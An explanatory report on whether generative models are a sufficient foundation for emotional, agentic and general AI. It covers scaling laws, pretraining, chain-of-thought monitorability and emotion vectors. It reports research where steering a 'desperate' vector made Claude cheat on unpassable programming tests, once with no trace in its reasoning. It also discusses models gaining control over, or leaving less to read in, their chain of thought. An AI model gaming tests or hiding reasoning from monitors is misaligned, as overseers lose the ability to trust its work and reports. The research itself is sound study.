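# Are generative models the foundation for emotional, agentic and general AI, or are separate breakthroughs needed?

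## What generative models are and what calling them a foundation would mean

A generative model is a computer model that has learned the statistical patterns in data, such as text, images, sound, video or protein sequences, well enough to produce new examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on generative models of text, known as large language models. Their makers now use the same models as the starting point for software that holds emotionally sensitive conversations, agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, and attempts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind. Researchers disagree about whether larger models and further training will be enough to produce these abilities, or whether each needs a separate breakthrough.

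### Learning by prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. In the first stage of training, its only task is to give a probability to every token that could come next. After "I like Brussels", a good model gives "sprouts" a high probability, "in" a lower one, and "seventeen" almost none. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more probable.

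The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave "sprouts" a probability of one half pays one bit. A model that gave it one in a hundred pays about 6.6 bits. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one depending on everything before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

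Lowering the total penalty therefore raises the probability the model assigns to real text as a whole. To write new text, a program draws a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and repeats.

Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, explain this with nearly the same sentence, leaving a gap before "sprouts" for the model to fill. They call this self-supervised learning and note that it avoids the cost of human annotation, which had limited earlier methods. Most image generators learn to remove noise from pictures instead of predicting tokens, but the answers also come from the data.

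### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

Commercial laboratories keep most of their methods for building models private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building two language models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

Pretraining came first and was by far the largest stage. The model learned to predict text from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other writing. Mid-training followed, with 100 billion tokens, under 2% as many. The model was still learning to predict text, but the team chose the data to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as a stage that strengthens chosen abilities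 while preserving general ones. The Olmo team then briefly trained the model on long documents so that it could work with inputs of up to 65,000 tokens.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate worked examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result and issue the reward.

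Training the 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days. About 47 of them went to pretraining, mid-training and training on long documents, and about nine to post-training. Those nine days include repeated trial runs to find good settings, so the final post-training runs were shorter. But the team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on fewer chips, to make a stronger version. The split between pretraining and post-training time may be different at the largest laboratories.

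The Olmo team blurred the line between the stages by deliberately putting instructions and written-out reasoning into the mid-training data, to prepare for post-training. A base model that reasons well may therefore owe some of its skill to text that its developers selected or generated for that purpose, although it still learned by prediction.

### Three abilities, defined by what a system does

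Emotional responsiveness means recognising emotions and responding suitably to them. An evaluator can test a system's recognition with messages whose emotional content people have already agreed on, and can test its responses by asking judges, or the people who wrote the messages, whether the replies are suitable. Neither ability requires the system to feel anything.

Agency means pursuing a goal through many actions in an environment and adjusting to the results. A chess program pursues checkmate over dozens of moves, though few people think it wants anything. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025), a survey of the field, quotes OpenAI's definition of agentic systems as those that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". The survey's own definition adds that the system has to adapt to a changing environment. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists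 the component skills as planning, using tools such as search engines or databases, and remembering what happened earlier in the task. An observer can check for these skills by looking at which actions the system took, whether it recovered from an error, and how long it kept going without help.

General intelligence is harder to define. This report's working definition is competence across most cognitive tasks, including the ability to learn new ones. OpenAI has used an economic standard. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the company counts a system as AGI if it works autonomously and "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Both definitions concern performance, so meeting them would not show whether a system is conscious.

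### The idea of a ladder

The idea that prediction is the bottom layer of intelligence is older than ChatGPT. At a machine-learning conference in 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes him as saying that unsupervised learning is "the bulk of the cake", learning from human labels is the icing, and RL is the cherry. What he called unsupervised learning is now usually called self-supervised learning.

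LeCun's argument was about how much information each kind of learning provides, and he gave estimates in *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017). An RL system receives a few bits of feedback on some of its attempts, such as whether it won. Human labels supply between 10 and 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the next frames of a video provides millions of bits per example, though LeCun warned that they are unreliable. He also quoted a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so setting the synapses requires about 10⁵ constraints per second, and only the senses deliver that much.

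LeCun's calculation supports a claim about where most learning comes from, but it does not imply that scaling up unsupervised learning will produce a system that acts. In the same talk, he described a complete agent as having perception, a model of the world, an objective, a part that proposes actions, and a part that predicts how well those actions will meet the objective.

In August 2021, Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their leading example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, which could take on a new task from a description in its prompt although nobody had trained it to do so. They chose "foundation" to stress that such models are central but incomplete. Two months later, in *Reflections on Foundation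 Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) answered critics who thought they were claiming more than that. They wrote that a foundation comes first but is unfinished by itself, and may need a great deal built on top of it. They had avoided "foundational" because it suggested that the models supply the basic principles of intelligence, and they wrote that they "neither claim nor believe that foundation models alone are the foundation of AI".

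OpenAI turned the layers into rungs in July 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), which relied on a document obtained by Bloomberg, the company had shared five levels with its staff:

- chatbots, which converse
- reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
- agents, which take actions
- innovators, which help with invention
- organizations, which do the work of an entire organisation

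Emotional responsiveness has no rung of its own.

By 2025, it was standard to describe more advanced AI as generative models with capabilities added in stages. Schneider defines agentic AI as foundation models with tools and memory, combined with RL, and places generative AI at level one of a five-level autonomy scale that starts at zero. The next capability he adds is continual learning, in which a system retains new knowledge and skills after training ends. Sang and colleagues summarize the approach as "LLM + RL + Task" and compare its unifying effect to that of Newton's mechanics on physics.

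These accounts describe the order in which the products appeared, but that order doesn't show that agents depend on generative models. Agents that learned by trial and error existed well before useful chatbots. In 2016, an agent from LeCun's laboratory won a competition for playing the video game Doom, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat one of the world's best players. Neither agent contained a language model. Schneider concedes that developers have built agents on other kinds of model. Chatbots may have reached the market first because text was plentiful and a wrong answer does less harm than a wrong purchase. To show that agency depends on a generative model, someone has to remove the model and see how much agency is left.

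### Three positions

One view is that the foundation is sufficient, and that emotional, agentic and general AI need only scale and known training methods. Its supporters point to scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls regularly as models and data grow. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes close to holding this view. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company said the AGI era had begun when it released the model in September 2026. Astra belongs to the same line of pretrained models as GPT-3. If Brockman is right about Astra, that line reached AGI without a new foundation.

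Others think generative models are only part of the foundation, so developers should keep them but also need something new. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is a fair example. He expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, and his laboratory builds its Gemini models by large-scale pretraining. But the laboratory must first overcome several technical limits, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

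LeCun thinks generative models are the wrong foundation. According to Analytics India Magazine, he has urged researchers to abandon them in favour of systems that model the world without generating data. His view of generative models has changed since 2017, when he called one family of them "extremely promising". But his current position is consistent with the claim he was defending then, that the "essence of intelligence is the ability to predict", because a system can predict without generating text or pictures.

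### What would count as a separate breakthrough

Nearly every capable system adds something to its base, so pointing at an addition settles little. Four questions make the dispute easier to check.

1. Was the added method already known before anyone applied it to generative models?
2. How much of the ability disappears without pretraining?
3. How much extra training did the ability need?
4. Does the same addition work on other bases?

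If a known method can produce an ability with little extra training, but fails without pretraining, that favours the sufficient view. If the ability requires a new method that also fails without pretraining, that favours the partial view. If the ability can be produced without pretraining, or a different base supports it equally well, the generative model is not essential to it.

RL is decades old. LeCun's slides cite a 1991 RL architecture by Richard Sutton that already combined learning with planning. The versions developers now use on language models also have newer parts. One popular algorithm, for instance, scores each answer against a group of other answers to the same question, so developers don't have to train a second network to estimate how good an answer is. People on opposite sides of the debate will judge differently whether such a refinement is a breakthrough.

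*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the effect of removing pretraining. It tests several ways of adapting the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to school mathematics problems. The best score was 67.6% starting from the pretrained model and 1.1% starting from a network of the same design with random parameters. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 68.5% and 26.6%. The random network's second score looks high, presumably because nonsense can satisfy some formatting rules by accident.

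Sang and colleagues explain that RL in particular suffers without pretraining because it can only reinforce what a system already does occasionally. A network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens will produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it will almost never be rewarded. A pretrained model makes plausible attempts from the start, and some of them succeed.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much the later training adds. They look for the shortest program P that reaches a target score δ on a task T when the program can use the model's parameters θ:

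C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

If a short program is enough to make a model do a task well, the model already held most of what the task needs. Without a program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The experiment started from the model's parameters at the end of pretraining, so the reasoning traces added later, in mid-training, cannot explain the result.

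Reaching a pretrained model's best score took a far longer program, up to 6.2 gigabytes for the smallest model in the study. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The authors conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. However, the post-training data included training examples for both tests, which could explain part of the effect, and school mathematics is a modest target. It is much less clear whether the same holds for problems that a base model almost never solves.

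The evidence on other foundations is more mixed. RL works without a language model, as the game-playing systems showed, but Sang and colleagues observe that these agents are highly specialised and rarely generalise beyond their training setting. Language lets one system read almost any task and issue almost any command. This evidence suggests that RL trains a system to pursue a goal, while the pretrained model provides much of the range of tasks it can handle. It doesn't rule out LeCun's alternative, a foundation that learns to predict without generating, which might do as well or better. Comparing a pretrained network with a random one shows only that some kind of pretraining matters.

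### How the definition changes the verdict

Even when people agree on the answers to these questions, whether a model counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition. For example, Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model qualifies as AGI, according to Constantin's summary in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). His fuller remarks were less definite. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it is "not unreasonable" to feel that its era has begun. Siegler himself thinks the term has become marketing.

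Seven weeks later Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report of his Wall Street Journal interview. Kanchwala's English report, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives a lower bar of human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities".

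How much continual learning matters depends on the definition of general AI. Schneider writes that current agents mostly learn from experience by rewriting their own instructions and notes, because continuous changes to a model's parameters remain unstable. Under OpenAI's economic definition, this weakness matters only to the extent that it makes a system worse at paid work, and good notes may compensate for much of it. Under a definition that requires every human cognitive ability, the weakness is disqualifying, because people keep learning all their lives. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether the foundation is sufficient.

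## How training on prediction produces abilities nobody trained for separately

The case that generative models are a sufficient foundation rests largely on scaling laws. As prediction error falls, models become able to do things that nobody trained them to do. Researchers can measure the error precisely, but they understand much less about how reducing it produces a particular ability.

### What a lower loss requires of a model

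Researchers call the average penalty per token the cross-entropy loss, and usually compute it with natural logarithms instead of in bits. Raschka (2026) also calls it log-perplexity in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 means a perplexity of about 7. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

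If p stands for the true probabilities of the text and q for the model's, the loss splits into two parts:

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when q matches p. Training can lower only the KL divergence, so a model close to the minimum loss has to give nearly the same probabilities as whatever process wrote the text.

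A supermarket receipt lists some prices and then a four-digit total. A model that can't add has to guess the total, and its loss can reach 2.3 nats per digit, or about 9 nats in all, while a model that can add has almost no loss. Memorising old receipts doesn't help with new ones, so training pushes the model towards addition, although nobody labelled anything as an addition problem.

But the formula constrains only the model's predictions, and a model of limited size can improve its predictions somewhat with shortcuts, such as guessing the first digit from the length of the list. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so an ability that matters a great deal to users can have little effect on it. If the digits of such totals make up one token in a million, learning to add perfectly lowers the overall loss by about 0.000002.

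### Prediction as compression

Good predictions also make text easier to compress. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. The sender gives each token a code whose length is close to the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so more likely tokens get shorter codes. The receiver's copy computes the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the text. The length of the compressed file is almost exactly the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits.

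In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), bases his account of modern AI on this equivalence. He thinks the field's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Across 31 public language models, average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text. The trend can't stay linear forever, because no score can exceed 100%, and a correlation with average scores is weak evidence about any single ability.

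### The Chinchilla law

In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E estimates the entropy of the text. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data. The law takes its name from Chinchilla, the team's model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Here is what the formula gives for that model and for one with ten times as much of both:

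| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the text (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as many, about 5.9 × 10²⁵. This increase halves the reducible part of the loss, from 0.247 to 0.124, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase. Both sides of the debate accept that the law implies diminishing returns, but they disagree about how much each small reduction matters. A difference of 0.12 per token adds up to about 120 over a text of a thousand tokens, which makes the larger model's probability for the real text about 10⁵³ times higher.

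In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the DeepMind team's charts and got different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With their unrounded values, the two losses become 1.97 and 1.89, and the reducible part falls from 0.157 to 0.069. The general shape stays the same, but the estimate of how much a perfect model could still gain changes by more than a third. E also depends on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so it isn't a universal limit on prediction.

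### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its input while its parameters stay the same, follows naturally from prediction. Suppose a web page lists English words with their French translations. After ten pairs, a model that has recognised the pattern can predict the French for the eleventh word, and it will predict every remaining line better than a model that hasn't. The web is full of glossaries, tables, and quizzes with answer keys, and a model that can work out what kind of text it is reading and continue it will predict all of them slightly better.

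This plausibly explains why GPT-3 could perform tasks from a description in its prompt. But the model loses what it learns this way once the prompt is gone, so in-context learning doesn't provide the continual learning that some definitions of general intelligence require.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. On some tests, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities really appear this way, researchers can't predict them from a smooth loss curve.

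Critics replied that the jumps might come from the scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, scores 11%. At 95% per token it scores 60%, and at 99% it scores 90%.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well even when their size and amount of training data differed, provided they shared the same data source, tokenization and architecture. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring methods. So the choice of scoring method can exaggerate a jump in performance, but it doesn't explain every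 jump.

Even multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from the loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks and found that each step in calculating the score from the model's raw probabilities weakened the statistical link with scale. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong, because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of all the wrong answers change.

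Nobody can say in general which abilities a model will have at a given loss. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The probability of a good answer

For later training, the average loss may be the wrong thing to measure. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied what a base model needs if developers are going to sample N answers from it and keep the best one. Researchers often use this procedure, called Best-of-N, as a guide to how well a model will do after RL. The paper defines a quantity called the coverage profile:

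Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the training data's distribution π, and π̂ is the model. The formula gives the share of answers from π whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability under π, and a lower share is better.

Two invented models show how coverage can differ from the loss. Model A makes every answer about 20 times rarer than it should be. Model B gets 97% of answers exactly right and makes the other 3% so rare that it will never produce them. With suitable numbers, both have a KL divergence of 3. Model A covers none of the answers at N = 10 and all of them at N = 100, while Model B misses 3% at both. The loss doesn't distinguish the models because it is an average, and they differ in how their errors are distributed.

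The difference also showed up in a small experiment where Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success for large N. The KL divergence of a whole answer also grew with the answer's length, which would suggest that long answers need exponentially more attempts, but coverage did not depend on length once training had converged.

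The paper's main theorem shows that next-token prediction improves coverage as a by-product, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy does. This helps explain how a model with an imperfect loss can still be an excellent starting point for RL, which needs some successful attempts to reinforce. The proofs assume that the model family can represent the data's true distribution, and some apply only to a simplified linear model. We don't yet know how much of frontier models' behaviour this mechanism explains.

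### Is a predictor limited to the level of its authors?

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He was responding to the common objection that a system trained to imitate human text can at best become as good as the people who wrote it. An author can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which the author never had to do. Similarly, scientific papers report results that their authors learned by running an experiment, but a predictor would have to infer those results without running it. A perfect predictor would therefore be far more capable than any of the authors.

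That argument concerns the best possible score, and real models are nowhere near it. The coverage results provide a more practical reply. Suppose the answers in the training data to some kind of problem are correct only 10% of the time, and the model reproduces that rate. If we sample 22 answers, at least one will be correct about 90% of the time, and a program that can recognise a correct answer will find it, so the model and the program together are much more reliable than a typical author.

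Chen and colleagues assume, however, that the data include good answers with at least some minimum probability, and they write that without this there is little hope of good coverage. Their theorem therefore gives no guarantee for problems that nobody in the data has solved. A model might still solve such a problem by combining methods it learned separately, just as it can add up a receipt it has never seen. The pass@k studies are attempts to measure whether RL extends this further. The objection fails as a general rule, but it is strongest for these unsolved problems, where pretraining alone offers the least assurance.

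### Is the text running out?

Under the Chinchilla law, parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. A model with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, more than 36 times as many as Olmo 3 was pretrained on, and developers can't keep finding new human writing at that rate. By the same law, if the supply stopped at 14 trillion tokens, no number of parameters could bring the loss below 1.78.

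However, that limit applies to only one way of training. Developers can reuse text, filter out the least useful parts, or have existing models write more. They can also improve the architecture and the training procedure, which changes the constants in the formula. A shortage of text is a good reason not to expect progress from size alone, but a weaker reason to doubt pretraining as a whole.

Frontier models may also use less computing power than outsiders assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Training the 700-billion-parameter model in the table above would take more than half that many. Anthropic's token counts are not public, so this doesn't prove that text is plentiful, but it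 does suggest that much of the recent improvement came from better methods and data, not only from larger training runs.

### Pretraining gains in 2026

Outsiders had to guess whether pretraining was still improving until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, report that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

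Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separate them, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The large improvements users saw over those years fit the view that pretraining supplies a base that later methods can build on for years, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that all progress comes from better prediction.

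The chart would hide some of the early progress if OpenAI did not correct for a change in its tokens. It started using a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o, and tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to cover more text and are harder to predict. OpenAI also acknowledges that the set of test code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

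Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep section of OpenAI's curve shows the company catching up. Anthropic's figures suggest that OpenAI's history is not the only cause. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. According to 机器之心, an unreleased model from November shows a sharp drop in loss, and its overall capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. One unreleased model doesn't establish a new trend, but the two companies' results contradict the claim that pretraining had stopped improving.

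The charts don't show whether returns on training compute are diminishing, because they plot loss against time. Raschka, who takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Lower loss accounts for only part of the progress in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out RL altogether. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore did not need a better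 predictor, though Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of the leading private models.

For those models, the capability indexes have not accelerated along with OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models could be equally good at predicting one token at a time but gain different amounts from being allowed to write a long solution.

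### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Solving problems without writing out the steps is the clearest recent example of an ability that improves with prediction. Reasoning models normally write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Without a chain of thought, the model has to solve the problem entirely through its internal activity.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this ability at OpenAI and found that it improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Some architecture changes also improved it. RL and training on text written by other models instead increased a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and also finds a strong correlation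 between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

The link has two plausible explanations. First, human writing often skips steps, such as the working before "hence x = 7" in a textbook, so a model that can do the skipped work predicts the text better. Second, larger models do more computation for each token. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the second point and reports an experiment with a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor.

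This is good evidence that pretraining supplies some of the reasoning itself, not only facts for later training to use. Better predictors are also harder to check, because developers read chains of thought to see what their models are doing, and these models leave them less to read. The evidence does not completely isolate the effect of prediction, since newer models with lower perplexity may also differ in architecture. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so adds computation that nobody can read.

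### What the bitter lesson implies

Both sides of the debate cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. He argued that, over the long run, general methods that can use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion with a fairly simple search on a huge scale. AlphaGo relied less on expert knowledge than earlier Go programs, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, was stronger still. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power.

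Supporters of scaling see next-token prediction as this kind of method. It has one simple objective, needs no programmed rules of grammar or arithmetic, and improves with more computing power. Critics answer that the training text is itself human knowledge, and that AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier versions of AlphaGo by learning without human games.

The essay compares general methods with hand-built ones, so it can't be used to choose between two sides that both propose general methods. It is a reason to doubt that a hand-coded module for emotion or planning will succeed. But it doesn't imply that every method that scales will eventually produce every ability, or that predicting text will scale better than learning from video or from the results of a system's own actions.

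## Where emotion concepts in language models come from

Emotion is a good test of whether a model can gain an ability by learning to predict text, without a module built for it. There is good evidence that language models learn emotion concepts during pretraining, and that post-training changes how an assistant uses them. Showing that a model feels anything would take separate evidence, which no experiment has provided so far.

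### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, an early example from OpenAI, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network was recurrent, an older design than today's language models. It processed text in order and kept a running summary of it in 4,096 numbers called units.

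The team then fitted a simple classifier to the units to test whether they could separate positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and mostly on one. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The unit also affected the text the network generated. The network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" when the team held the unit at a positive value, and complaints about broken products, with some praise mixed in, when they held it at a negative one.

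The training task explains why such a unit would form. A reviewer who is angry in the first sentence is probably still angry in the fifth, so a network that tracks the reviewer's opinion predicts the later words slightly better. The OpenAI team wrote in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that the result surprised them and that they believed it was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step.

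Their evidence was narrower than that. Product reviews exist to express opinions, and the network performed worse as text became less like a review. It had also learned only a scale from bad to good, which can't distinguish grief from anger. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) cites later work that found emotional content spread across many units, and researchers now mostly look for patterns across a whole layer of a network.

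### How to extract an emotion vector

At each layer, a language model represents each token as an activation, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the text involves the emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues extracted such vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

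They started with 171 words for emotions. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, which makes 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations. The team then fed the stories back into the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. Two subtractions turned these averages into vectors:

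v_e = mean_e(h) − mean(h)

v′_e = v_e − U Uᵀ v_e

Here mean_e(h) is the average activation over the stories about emotion e, and mean(h) is the average over all the emotions. Subtracting mean(h) removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. U contains the main directions in which activations vary during emotionally neutral conversations, enough to account for half the variation. The second subtraction removes those directions because they probably reflect something other than emotion.

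The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to individual words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changed between versions of the message. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose approached dangerous levels.

The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the way people rate emotions. Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how intense it is). The direction along which the 171 vectors differed most had a correlation of 0.81 with human valence ratings, and the next most important direction had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal ratings. Both figures come from the 45 emotions for which the team had ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because they expect much simpler representations of words to have a similar structure.

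### What the vectors do in Claude

A vector can track an emotion without affecting what the model does. To look for an effect, the team listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between them in 4,032 pairings. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

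The team then added vectors to the model's activations while it read half of the activities, a technique called steering. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance against another would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303.

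Each added vector was half as long as a typical activation, which is large enough that it might change the model's choices simply by disturbing it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in two of Alibaba's small Qwen models. A classifier using only the emotion directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time. But removing those directions reduced the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than equally large changes in random directions did. On film reviews, the extra loss was below one point and not statistically reliable. A model can therefore contain emotional information that it barely relies on for a given task.

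Disturbance alone does not explain the Claude result well. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation the team had measured beforehand (r = 0.85). Random disturbance would not raise scores for some emotions and lower them for others in that pattern.

Weaker steering also changed how often Claude cheated on programming tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, its cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, Claude cheated without any sign of emotion in its written reasoning.

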